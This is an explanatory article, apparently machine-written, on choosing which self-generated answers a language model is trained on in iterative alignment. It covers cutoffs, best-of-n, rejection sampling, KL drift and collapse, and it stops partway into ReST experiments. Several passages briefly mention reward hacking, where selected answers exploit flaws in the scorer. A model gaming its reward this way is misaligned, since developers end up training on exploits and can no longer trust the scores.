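# Choosing which of its own answers a model is trained on: fixed cutoffs, changing thresholds, rejection sampling and best-of-n in iterative alignment

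## How a model is trained on its own filtered answers

Developers of language models often train a model on text that the same model wrote. The model answers each of a large set of prompts several times, a scorer rates the answers, a filter removes some of them, and the developers train the model on the rest. They then repeat the cycle with the updated model. The procedure is a form of *iterative alignment* when its aim is to make a model behave as people want, for instance to be helpful without assisting in harm. The same cycle also makes models better at mathematics and programming. Many of the published experiments come from those subjects because a computer can check a sum far more easily than it can check whether advice was honest.

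The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method as one of the most widely used and least documented in preference training, with no canonical implementation. A developer has to decide how strict the filter should be and whether to change its strictness during training. A loose filter lets the model's mistakes into its training data, while a strict one leaves few answers, which may all be similar. Repeated training on model output can also cause *model collapse*, a progressive loss of quality or variety. A filter can't be better than its scorer. If the scorer has a flaw, the highest-scoring answers may be the ones that exploit it, which is called *reward hacking*. Because the model's answers change as it trains, the strictness that suited the first round may not suit later ones.

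### One round, step by step

Each cycle of generating, scoring, filtering and training is a *round*. It starts with a set of prompts, most commonly those from the model's earlier instruction training, although Lambert warns that reusing all of them can cause some overfitting. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. It generates each answer by drawing at random from a probability distribution over possible answers to the prompt, so repeated draws on one prompt usually give different answers.

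Each answer is then scored. For a mathematics problem or a programming task, the scorer can be a *verifier*, a check that returns pass or fail, such as matching a known answer or running unit tests. A verifier can still miss errors. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *B-STaR* that a solution can contain wrong steps and still reach the right result. Good conduct usually has no such check, so developers use a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a number meant to predict human preference. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained one on a public collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and it agreed with the recorded human choice on about 75% of held-out pairs. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) list other ways to score an answer: adherence to written principles, agreement with the majority of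 the model's own answers, or the model's own verdict. They warn that a model's biases can grow when it judges its own answers.

The filter then applies a rule to the scores. The share of answers that pass is the *acceptance rate*.

In the simplest version the developers train on the survivors by *supervised fine-tuning*, which means adjusting the model to raise the probability of each answer in the training set. Rejected answers have no influence at all. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, show how this relates to reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The direction in which to change the model so as to raise its expected reward is then the average, over sampled answers, of

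1(answer is correct) × ∇ log p(answer | prompt),

where the first factor is 1 or 0 and the second is the change that would make that answer more likely. Every wrong answer contributes zero. Discarding the wrong answers and fine-tuning on the others therefore approximates a standard reinforcement learning update, except that developers usually take many training steps on one batch of answers before sampling again.

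A common alternative is to pair a better answer with a worse one to the same prompt and train the policy to favour the better one. Developers often do this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from the pairs, without a reward model during the training step. They can also filter the pairs. In *SparseRM* (2025), the policy writes two candidate answers to each question in every round, a small reward model scores both, and the pair is discarded if the supposedly better answer scores lower. A stricter rule would require a minimum *margin*, the difference between the two scores.

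After training, the new policy generates the next batch of answers. According to Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, such a loop must run without ongoing human annotation, and each round must build on the output of earlier ones. It can still use a separate reward model or verifier.

### From self-training to STaR

The idea is much older than language models. In *self-training*, a classifier learns from a few labelled examples, labels the unlabelled ones, and trains again on the labels it is most confident in. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, place it among the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data. The selection is necessary because a classifier that accepts all of its own labels at once ends up performing exactly as it did before. Many of today's filtering rules appear in that literature. Some researchers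 fixed a confidence threshold. Others kept the most confident share of the labels and increased that share each round until it reached one half. Still others computed a threshold from a bound on the expected error. Amini and colleagues note that the best threshold may differ at every round.

In self-training, the labels are only as good as the classifier. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration, a way to produce labels better than the learner's own. A fast neural network (the apprentice) learned the board game Hex by imitating a slow tree search (the expert). The trained network then guided the search, which made the expert stronger. In one test, the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) builds on this method.

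Expert iteration inspired Zelikman and colleagues to develop STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", in 2022, and most current versions of the loop descend from STaR. Their model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. They kept the reasoning that reached the known correct answer, fine-tuned on it to produce the next model, and repeated the process until performance levelled off. The filter takes the role of the expert in expert iteration, but it does not improve between rounds.

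In this loop, a question that the model always gets wrong supplies no training data, so progress stops once the model can solve no new questions. To get round this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each failed question, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed. A model of six billion parameters trained this way scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. This result concerns problem solving and has no bearing on whether a model behaves well. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, but reports that STaR often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy.

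Versions for alignment followed in 2023. RAFT, by Dong and colleagues, uses a reward model in place of the known answer. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes another method from that year, ReST, which has separate stages for enlarging the dataset and improving the policy.

### Rules for deciding what to keep

The policy generates n answers to each prompt, and the scorer gives each answer a number. An *absolute cutoff* keeps every answer whose score reaches a set value, usually written τ. Zeng and colleagues keep only answers that score strictly above τ. A *relative cutoff* keeps a set share of the current answers, such as the top quarter, however good or bad they are. *Best-of-n* keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, so its acceptance rate is always 1/n. *Top-k over all prompts* pools the answers to all prompts and keeps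 the k highest-scoring ones.

Best-of-n and top-k can select different training sets even when they keep the same number of answers. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. The best answers per prompt score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The five best answers in the whole pool score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and two of them belong to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Top-k can therefore drop a hard prompt from training when it selects from the whole pool.

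It can also drop a prompt for no good reason. Reward models commonly learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, under the assumption, which Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write out, that the probability of a person preferring answer a to answer b is

σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference matters. Add 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and the predictions on the training comparisons stay exactly the same, so those comparisons cannot settle whether a 0.7 on one prompt is as good as a 0.7 on another. An absolute cutoff or a pooled top-k relies on precisely that. Best-of-n does not, and Dong and colleagues give its indifference to the scale of the reward as one of its attractions.

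Any of these rules can stay the same throughout a run or change between rounds. A *rising threshold* is a cutoff that goes up on a schedule, and a *decaying threshold* is one that goes down. An *adaptive threshold* is one that the developers or a program reset each round based on measurements instead of a schedule. Zeng and colleagues, for example, try several cutoffs on a small sample of training questions and adopt the one that best balances having enough correct answers against letting in few wrong ones. All three kinds of threshold work only with graded scores, because when a verifier returns only 1 or 0, every cutoff between the two keeps the same answers.

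### Eight scores, two rounds

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to one prompt in round 1, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. After training, its eight answers in round 2 score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. In a real run, each rule would lead to different scores in round 2, but this example uses the same scores throughout to make the rules easier to compare. The adaptive rule in the table sets the cutoff at each round's average score, which is 0.51 in round 1 and 0.70 in round 2.

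| Rule | Kept in round 1 | Kept in round 2 | Average score of kept answers, round 1 | Average score of kept answers, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8 | 8 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Fixed cutoff at 0.6 | 3 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Top quarter | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Best-of-8 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rising cutoff, 0.6 then 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Decaying cutoff, 0.6 then 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
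| Adaptive cutoff at the round's average | 3 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The fixed cutoff becomes a much weaker filter as the model improves. The answers it keeps score 0.22 above the policy's average in round 1 but only 0.03 above it in round 2, which leaves the policy little to learn from them. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 holds the acceptance rate at three in eight, so a threshold that rises in step with the scores acts much like a relative cutoff. A threshold that rises faster than the model improves leaves nothing to train on. Relative rules always keep some answers, even when all eight are bad.

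Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 in round 2 lets every answer through. Supervised fine-tuning on an unfiltered sample of a policy's own answers does not, on average, push the policy toward better ones, a long-known problem with self-training. A decaying threshold could still be useful if the reduction were smaller or the scores were more widely spread, because it would then let in more varied answers while still excluding the worst.

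Best-of-8 has the highest average score but keeps only one answer per prompt. If that answer scored 0.9 by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, the model trains only on the exploit for this prompt. The rules are also hard to compare because, as the table shows, the fixed cutoff produces seven times as much training data in round 2 as best-of-8 does. A difference in results could therefore come from the amount of data as easily as from how it was selected.

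### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

In statistics, rejection sampling is an exact method for drawing from a distribution q when only draws from another distribution p are available. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, the method requires a number M such that q(x)/p(x) is at most M for every x. Each x drawn from p is kept with probability q(x)/(M·p(x)) and otherwise discarded. The kept draws follow q.

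Say a policy gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and the target is an even split. The largest ratio of q to p is 0.5/0.2, so M is 2.5. The formula keeps every B and a quarter of the A's, which leaves about twenty of each from a hundred draws. To reach the target proportions, the method discards A's at random, even though they are no worse than the ones it keeps. The overall acceptance rate is 1/M, and M can be enormous for objects as complicated as long texts, so the method can waste nearly all of its draws.

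Most papers on language models use *rejection sampling* more loosely, to mean sampling many answers and keeping the best or the ones that pass a filter. Xiong and colleagues point out that many authors use it for best-of-n. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a programming system whose developers filtered attempted repairs by accuracy in locating the fault and similarity of the patch. Lambert explains the borrowed name by analogy, with the current policy as p, high-quality answers as q and the reward model as the acceptance test. *Rejection sampling fine-tuning* therefore means supervised fine-tuning on sampled answers that pass a filter of any kind.

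For an absolute cutoff, the analogy to rejection sampling is exact. Let p be the policy's own distribution, and let q be p restricted to passing answers and rescaled to sum to one. The ratio q/p is then the same for every passing answer, and M equals that ratio, so the formula keeps passing answers with probability 1 and failing ones with probability 0. Best-of-n does not fit, because whether an answer is kept depends on the other answers in its batch. Neither description covers what happens over many rounds, when the answers kept in each round change the distribution that the next round samples from and the filter's effects compound.

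"Best-of-n" also has two meanings. Lambert explains that it often refers to a way of answering a user, in which the model generates n answers, the user is shown the best one, and the model stays unchanged. When the term refers to training, the selected answers are used to update the model.

### What else changes between rounds

Papers use the word "curriculum" for two different decisions. Usually, a curriculum orders the *prompts*, so that a model learns from easy problems before hard ones. But Amini and colleagues also use "curriculum learning" for a scheme that sets no order in advance. It accepts the most confident of a classifier's labels, then loosens this relative cutoff by widening the accepted percentile in steps of 0.2. A developer can order prompts without changing the cutoff on answers, or the reverse, and a benefit from well-ordered prompts is not evidence for a changing cutoff.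 The two interact, however, because a strict cutoff early in training removes most answers to hard prompts and so unintentionally produces an easy-to-hard order.

Sampling *temperature* controls how varied the policy's answers are, and therefore what the filter can choose from. Higher temperatures produce more variety and lower ones more repetition. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the common range, with 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Going from 8 to 32 answers makes best-of-n four times as selective. Under an absolute cutoff, the same increase leaves the acceptance rate unchanged but makes a hard prompt more likely to yield at least one accepted answer. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes about a third of the time with 8 answers and about four fifths of the time with 32.

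Methods also differ in which model they train each round. Zelikman and colleagues restart from the original model and train it on the newest data to avoid overfitting, so one round affects the next only through the answers the model wrote. Dong and colleagues continue training the current model, so changes to its weights accumulate. Zeng and colleagues do the same, and argue that restarting is impractical with large datasets. Anthony and colleagues tried both discarding each round's data and pooling the data from all rounds. Pooling keeps answers in the training set that passed an early, perhaps looser filter.

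Some developers also keep the policy close to its starting point. The usual measure of how far it has moved is the *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. Dong and colleagues offer an optional KL penalty that is applied during filtering. It lowers an answer's score according to how much more probable the answer is under the current model than under the original, so the filter can reject a high-scoring answer that the original model was much less likely to produce.

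Training on preference pairs adds one more setting, the reference model against which DPO measures change. Xiong and colleagues use the initial model as the reference in every round, and contrast this with work that uses the previous round's model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that poor choices of sampling and reference model can make a policy oscillate from round to round or lose nearly all its variety, so a run can collapse even when the filter is not at fault.

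## What theory predicts when a filter is applied round after round

Simple algebra is enough to work out what repeated filtering does to a policy in an idealised case. Suppose there is only one prompt, each possible answer has a fixed score, no two answers tie, and no single answer is likely enough to turn up twice. The developers can draw unlimited answers, and training makes the next policy reproduce exactly the distribution of answers that the filter kept. No real run comes close to this, but the case separates the effect of the filter from the effects of sampling and training. The calculations below are derived from these assumptions, not taken from a published paper, unless one is named.

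### Absolute cutoffs

An answer y drawn from the starting policy p₀ passes the cutoff τ with probability α, the acceptance rate. After one round of filtering and training, the new policy is

p₁(y) = p₀(y)/α if y passes, and 0 if it does not.

p₁ is p₀ conditioned on passing, which makes each passing answer 1/α times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's answers, so here it is log(1/α). If a quarter of the answers pass the cutoff, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.39 nats.

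If the developers repeat the round with the same cutoff, nothing changes, because every answer already passes. If they use a different cutoff, the surviving answers are those that pass the higher of the two. After any number of rounds, the policy is p₀ conditioned on passing the highest cutoff used so far.

The final policy therefore depends only on the highest cutoff applied, not on the order of the cutoffs, and this holds for adaptive thresholds too. A rising threshold produces the same final policy as a single round at its last cutoff. A decaying threshold has no effect after its first step, because the policy no longer produces the answers that the looser cutoffs would let in.

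In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) derive the same one-round formula and use it to argue against assuming unlimited samples. The formula implies that a single round lifts any model to the cutoff, however weak it was at the start, and they point out that this does not happen in practice.

### Relative cutoffs and best-of-n

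A relative cutoff rejects some answers in every round because it moves with the policy. Keeping the top 1/4 in each of three rounds leaves the top 1/64 of the original distribution, at a KL divergence of 3 log 4 = 4.16 nats. A rising absolute cutoff would give the same result if it accepted the top 1/4 of the original distribution in round 1, the top 1/16 in round 2 and the top 1/64 in round 3.

Best-of-n also selects more strongly with each round. Let u be an answer's percentile among the original policy's answers, as a number between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. In round 2 the policy draws n answers from this new distribution, so the probability that all of them fall below u is (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u to the power n². After t rounds the exponent is nᵗ, so t rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-nᵗ. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues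 (2024) use this identity in *BOND* to justify training repeatedly with a small n.

In this ideal case, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the original policy is log N − (N−1)/N. Three rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-64, so the resulting policy's KL divergence from the original is log 64 − 63/64 ≈ 3.17 nats.

| Rule | KL after round 1 | KL after round 2 | KL after round 3 | Acceptance rate in round 3 |
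|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff that a quarter pass at first | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 100% |
| Decaying cutoff that a quarter pass at first | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 100% |
| Top quarter | 1.39 | 2.77 | 4.16 | 25% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 25% |

Best-of-4 and the top-quarter rule both keep one answer in four, but best-of-4 moves the policy less because it keeps the best answer in each batch of four even when all four are weak. About 32% of the time (0.75⁴), none of the four is in the policy's top quarter, so best-of-4 keeps an answer that a top-quarter rule ranking an unlimited pool would reject. The two rules are identical when each prompt has only four answers, and the difference between them grows as the top-quarter rule ranks more answers per prompt.

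These figures understate how much variety the policy has lost. The table gives the KL divergence from new to old, which is the average surprise of the new answers under the old policy. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence from old to new, at N − 1 − log N. For best-of-64 that is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 from new to old. The reverse figure is much larger because the old policy's typical answers have become almost impossible under the new one, whereas the winning answers were never especially improbable under the old. With a strict cutoff the reverse divergence is infinite, since rejected answers have probability zero. A low KL figure from new to old is therefore weak evidence that a policy has kept its variety.

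### Pass/fail filters leave relative odds alone

A verifier gives every correct answer the same score, so the assumption of no ties fails. The formula for p₁ still holds, and it divides the probability of every passing answer by the same α, which leaves the ratio between any two of them unchanged. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time, by a second 6% and by a third 4%, and otherwise gets it wrong. Exact filtering raises these shares to 75%, 15% and 10%, so the most common method is still five times as common as the second.

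Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take this filtered distribution as the ideal target for training on problems with a verifier. Among all policies that always answer correctly, it has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. So if a model trained with a verifier ends up with fewer ways to solve a problem, the cause must lie in the sampling or the training rather than in exact filtering.

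With a verifier, best-of-n that breaks ties at random returns a wrong answer only when all n answers are wrong. If a quarter of answers are accepted at the start, best-of-4 cuts the share of wrong answers from 75% to 32% in round 1, 1% in round 2 and about one in a hundred million in round 3. By then nearly every answer passes, so selection has almost no further effect, and the policy has moved 1.39 nats, the same as with the fixed cutoff. The 3.17 nats in the table require a scorer that always ranks a slightly better answer above a good one.

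Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that log n − (n−1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Its true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that the formula's error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If n is 64 and δ is one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.01 nats. Long free-form answers probably have a δ that small, but one-word answers often will not.

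Graded scores change the odds among good answers in every round. For two answers at the 99th and 90th percentiles of the original policy, one round of best-of-4 multiplies the odds of the better answer relative to the other by 1.3, and three rounds multiply them by about 400. If the scorer's preference between two good answers is mostly a matter of taste or length, repeated best-of-n will turn that preference into near-certainty. This matters more for alignment training, which usually depends on graded reward models, than for mathematics with a verifier.

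### Why schedules can still matter

In the ideal case, the order of the cutoffs has no effect, so if one order works better than another, at least one assumption behind the ideal case must be false. The main possible causes are noisy scores, limited samples, imperfect training, and learning that carries over between prompts.

When the scorer is noisy, repeating a filter at the same cutoff keeps improving the policy, but the order of different cutoffs still doesn't matter. Suppose a model or person scores the same answer differently each time, so that a good answer passes 90% of the time and a bad one 30%. Each round at the same cutoff then triples the odds in favour of the good answer. A policy that starts with equal shares of both gives good answers 75% of the time after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three. A decaying threshold also keeps selecting after its first step. But the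 final odds depend on the product of each round's pass rates, which is the same in any order, so rising and decaying schedules with the same cutoffs still produce the same policy. A reward model with fixed weights isn't noisy in this sense, because it makes the same mistakes every time. In the long run the model converges to whatever the verifier treats as true, as *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows for retraining with a verifier.

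The order of cutoffs does matter when samples are limited. If only 1 in 64 of the original policy's answers passes a cutoff, each accepted answer takes 64 draws on average. Reaching the same cutoff in three rounds that each accept a quarter of answers takes 4 draws per accepted answer in each round, or 12 in all. A rising threshold therefore needs far fewer draws, provided that training between rounds works well. Sessa and colleagues give the same reason for repeating best-of-n with a small n. They add that when n is large, small errors in estimating an answer's percentile have a large effect on the target. A strict cutoff in round 1 also leaves few examples, so by chance some rare but good answers will be missing from the training set, and a looser cutoff in a later round cannot easily bring them back.

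Imperfect training can make even a fixed pass/fail filter useful for many rounds. In *RL-STaR*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) analyse a model that chooses each reasoning step based only on the previous one. Their smallest example has two steps with two options each, and two wrong steps in a row lead back to the right answer. Suppose the model takes the correct step 60% of the time. It reaches the right answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, and the filter keeps all of those attempts, including the ones with two wrong steps. If the model could memorise whole solutions, it would be right every time after one round. Because it can only learn how often to take each step, the probability of a correct step rises to 0.36/0.52, or 69%, and that of a right answer to 57%. Two more rounds with the same filter raise the probability of a right answer to 72% and then 93%. A model that starts at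 50% on both steps never improves. This is consistent with the requirement Chang and colleagues prove, that the starting model must beat random guessing on every step except at most one, where it must do no worse.

The training objective also affects how varied a model's answers are. Kruszewski and colleagues contrast two ways of measuring how far a policy is from the filtered target. Supervised fine-tuning on accepted answers penalises the policy for missing any of them, so the policy tends to cover them all but also produces some bad answers. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty penalises bad answers but barely penalises missing good ones. In their experiments on machine-checked proofs, a problem-solving task, the objectives closest to the supervised kind solved the most theorems when the model had 256 attempts. Sessa and colleagues compared the same two objectives on a task nearer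 to alignment, writing summaries scored by a reward model. Training only on best-of-8 winners reached lower scores than the second objective. A mixture of the two scored about as well as the second and stayed closer to the whole best-of-8 distribution.

With more than one prompt, what a model learns from one can change its answers to another. An early strict cutoff favours easy prompts, and whether it also helps with harder ones depends on how much of that learning carries over. Neither the one-prompt calculation nor a theory that treats each prompt separately can predict this.

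### Better models accept more data

Liu and colleagues analyze training with limited samples. In each round the model answers n questions, and training picks the model that best fits the accepted answers from a finite set of models that includes the ideal one. They prove that the average score after one round is at least the cutoff τ multiplied by one minus an error term, which shrinks with the square root of the number of accepted answers. Raising τ can therefore produce a better model, but it leaves fewer answers to learn from. The error term is also larger when some questions have a much lower acceptance rate than the average, as hard questions do under a strict cutoff. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves a similar square-root rate for models that score their own answers.

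For several rounds in a row, Liu and colleagues restrict themselves to a pass/fail verifier. If x is the model's current accuracy, the accuracy they can guarantee after the next round is, leaving out a small correction,

F(x) = 1 − γ − A/√x.

Here γ is the small share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average, and A falls as the number of questions per round rises. A more accurate model has more of its answers accepted, which reduces the last term and raises the next guarantee. With γ = 0 and A = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, a model that starts at 30% accuracy has guarantees of 63%, 75% and 77% in successive rounds, levelling off just above 77%. A model that starts at 4% has a guarantee of zero, because it produces too few correct answers to learn from. One that starts at 90% is guaranteed only 79%, which is below its starting accuracy. This does not prove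 that its accuracy will fall, but the theory does not rule it out.

Their experiments, which ran three rounds on two sets of mathematics problems with models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, roughly followed this pattern. On an easy set, Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7%, while a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 37% to 54%. On harder word problems, the smallest model rose from 3.0% to 3.6% after one round but was at 2.7% after three, while Qwen3-32B gained five points. The number of questions mattered as much as the starting point. With 600 questions per round, Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 23.5%, and with 2,400 it rose to 30.7%. Allowing up to 16 attempts per question instead of one raised the final figure to 32.9%. The same filter can therefore improve or damage a model depending on how many answers it has to choose from, so a comparison of cutoffs is hard to interpret unless it controls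 for that number.

The theory also covers prompt order. Liu and colleagues compare training on easy, medium and hard questions in turn with training on an even mixture in every round. Their bounds favour the easy-to-hard order when difficulty rises at a moderate pace and each round has enough questions. If the steps in difficulty are too small, the order hardly differs from the mixture, and if they are too large, the model reaches the hard questions before it can answer enough of them. When a model with one billion parameters was trained to find shortest paths through a network, it needed roughly 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round before the easy-to-hard order did better than the mixture.

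They then varied how strictly Qwen3-8B's training followed the order on ten types of mathematics problem. In nine of the ten, a partial curriculum that mixed some of every difficulty into every round worked better than a strict one. On long sums, the partial version gained up to 17 points over the even mixture, and the strict version gained 11. On nearest whole-number roots, the partial version gained at best 2.5 points, and the strict version lost 6.6. The verifier was pass/fail throughout, so the experiment did not test changing thresholds.

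### Growing the training set

In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ask how many accepted answers to train on in each round when the total budget is fixed. They use the same filter in every round, which keeps each answer with probability equal to its score, a number between 0 and 1.

In the simplest model, answers are numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the scorer prefers numbers near zero. Training can move the centre of the curve but cannot change its width. If the scorer's preference is as wide as the curve, each round halves the distance between the centre and zero. Each round also adds a random error to the centre, because it trains on a limited sample. Every later round halves that error, but an error from the last round remains in full. The best plan is therefore to double the number of accepted answers every round. With a budget of 700 answers over three rounds, using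 100, 200 and then 400 makes the variance of the final error 22% lower than using 233 each time.

This result depends heavily on the fixed width. Filtering narrows the spread of the accepted numbers, but the model cannot represent a narrower curve, so training restores the lost variety each round. With perfect fitting, a centre that starts at 8 would move to 4, then 2.7, then 2. In the model of Yang and colleagues, it moves to 4, 2 and 1. Progress is faster with the fixed width because the restored variety gives the next round more to select from. The fixed width also prevents this example from showing a loss of diversity.

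The paper's more general theorems replace the bell curve with any model that meets certain smoothness conditions and takes one training step per round. If the number of accepted answers stays constant from round to round, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the model remains short of the best achievable score by an amount proportional to one over the square root of that number. If the number grows, the model can get arbitrarily close to the best score. In the worst case, growth by a constant factor per round takes no more compute than slower growth. The theorems keep the size of the training step fixed, so they don't compare these schedules with shrinking the step, which is another standard way to reduce this kind of random error.

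Yang and colleagues tested the idea on grade-school mathematics problems with the language model Llama-3-8B. They kept solutions with the right final answer and compared training sets of constant size with sets that grew by a fixed amount or doubled each round. Before this training, the model solved 35.0% of the medium-difficulty problems. The best of three constant sizes raised this to 41.7%, and doubling raised it to 47.3%. On the easy and hard problems, doubling beat the best constant size by less than two percentage points. In a separate test on removing noise from images, the sets that grew by a percentage grew by only 5% or 10% per round. They beat the constant sizes but did slightly worse than adding a fixed amount each round at one of the two noise levels. Both tasks have known right answers, and the mathematics result supports larger training sets in later rounds, not higher cutoffs.

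Together with the work of Liu and colleagues, it even suggests a drawback to raising the cutoff. If the number of draws is fixed, an improving model already gets a larger training set each round under a fixed cutoff. Raising the cutoff to hold the acceptance rate steady cancels that growth, so developers would have to draw more answers in later rounds to make up for it.

### Repeated preference and retained data

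Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a softer form of selection. Image-generation services often show a user four pictures, and the ones users pick can end up in the training data of later models. In the theory, the model produces K samples and a chooser picks one, with each sample's probability proportional to eʳ, where r is the sample's score. A sample that scores one point higher than another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. The next model is assumed to reproduce the distribution of picks exactly.

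When K is very large, each round of soft choice multiplies the probability of every sample by eʳ, then renormalises. After t rounds the factor is eᵗʳ. The resulting distribution also maximises the usual objective in preference training, the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, with β = 1/t. More rounds thus have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty. Repeated best-of-n weakens the penalty much faster. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n solves the same kind of objective with β = 1/(n−1) if the score is the logarithm of a sample's percentile. Between the first round and the third, β falls from 1 to 1/3 under soft choice and from 1/3 to 1/63 under best-of-4. These values are not directly comparable because the two methods use different scores, but β falls as 1/t under soft choice and roughly geometrically under best-of-n.

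For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of eʳ rises in each round by at least

((K−1)/K) × (variance of eʳ) / (highest possible eʳ).

The average score is guaranteed to rise only while scores still vary, and each round of selection reduces that variation. Eventually the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. If the starting model has some chance of producing a top-scoring sample, the process converges to the starting model conditioned on the top score. An absolute cutoff that kept only top-scoring samples would produce the same distribution in one round. Repeated selection therefore both maximises the preference score and reduces variety, even if the scorer has no flaws.

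Their experiments used simple shapes and small images, with no language model. When the score rewarded pictures of aeroplanes, an image generator drifted over ten rounds towards producing only aeroplanes. In another run, the score was a classifier's confidence in its own label, whatever the label was. The mix of subjects still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some subjects than others. *SIFR* (2026) reports a similar collapse from repeated reward-weighted training of flow models, which turn random noise into samples.

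Mixing unfiltered data into each round limits how far the model drifts. Suppose 80% of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference and 20% from the latest picks. Under perfect fitting, no answer's probability can ever fall below 80% of its probability in the reference. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the picks make up less than 1/K of the data, where K is the number of candidates, the KL divergence from the reference stays below a fixed bound in every round. For four candidates and 20% picks, the bound is log 4, or 1.39 nats. The average score still ends up above the reference's, but it cannot reach the maximum. The reference can be real data or samples saved from the starting model, so a developer can limit drift this way without fresh human-written text. In Ferbach and colleagues' image experiment, a mixture with one third picks kept the subjects roughly balanced while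 the score rose and then settled. The theorem doesn't cover that mixture for three or more candidates, which suggests that the proven limit is cautious.

Retaining real data does not always protect a model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found, again with images, that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when someone had deliberately corrupted the choices. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), Qiao, Du and colleagues study filters that select samples resembling a local collection of real data, such as one hospital's records. If the collection lacks the rarer cases, the filter discards them, and the paper proves that this speeds up collapse.

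A model can also avoid collapse without real data. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, switch at random between two scores, for example one for factual accuracy and one for creativity. If the best samples under one score do badly under the other, the model settles into a mixture of both groups, in shares close to how often each score is used. When both scores are equally likely to be used, and each boosts the other's best samples at most a tenth as much as its own, each group ends up with between 44% and 56% of the total. The guarantee covers the balance between the two groups, not variety within either, and it assumes that preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets people's preferences shift in response to what the model produces. The preferences can then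 drift, and the model can still lose diversity. The paper's tests included GPT-2, a small language model, trained on news text.

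## Experiments with fixed and rising cutoffs

In the ideal case, a rising threshold ends at the same policy as a single round at its highest cutoff. ReST, the method that brought rising thresholds into language-model training, departs from that case in several ways. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) presented it as an alignment method in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, but tested it only on machine translation, using a reward model to score the translations. As in alignment training, the scores were graded and could be wrong, but the experiments did not test honesty or harm.

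### One dataset, several cutoffs

ReST alternates between *Grow* and *Improve* steps. In a Grow step, the policy translates every source sentence in the training set many times, and the reward model scores the translations. Gulcehre and colleagues add these to the original human translations. In an Improve step, they keep only the translations that score above a cutoff τ and fine-tune the policy on them. They then raise τ and run another Improve step on the same scored translations. Only the last policy in this sequence generates the next dataset.

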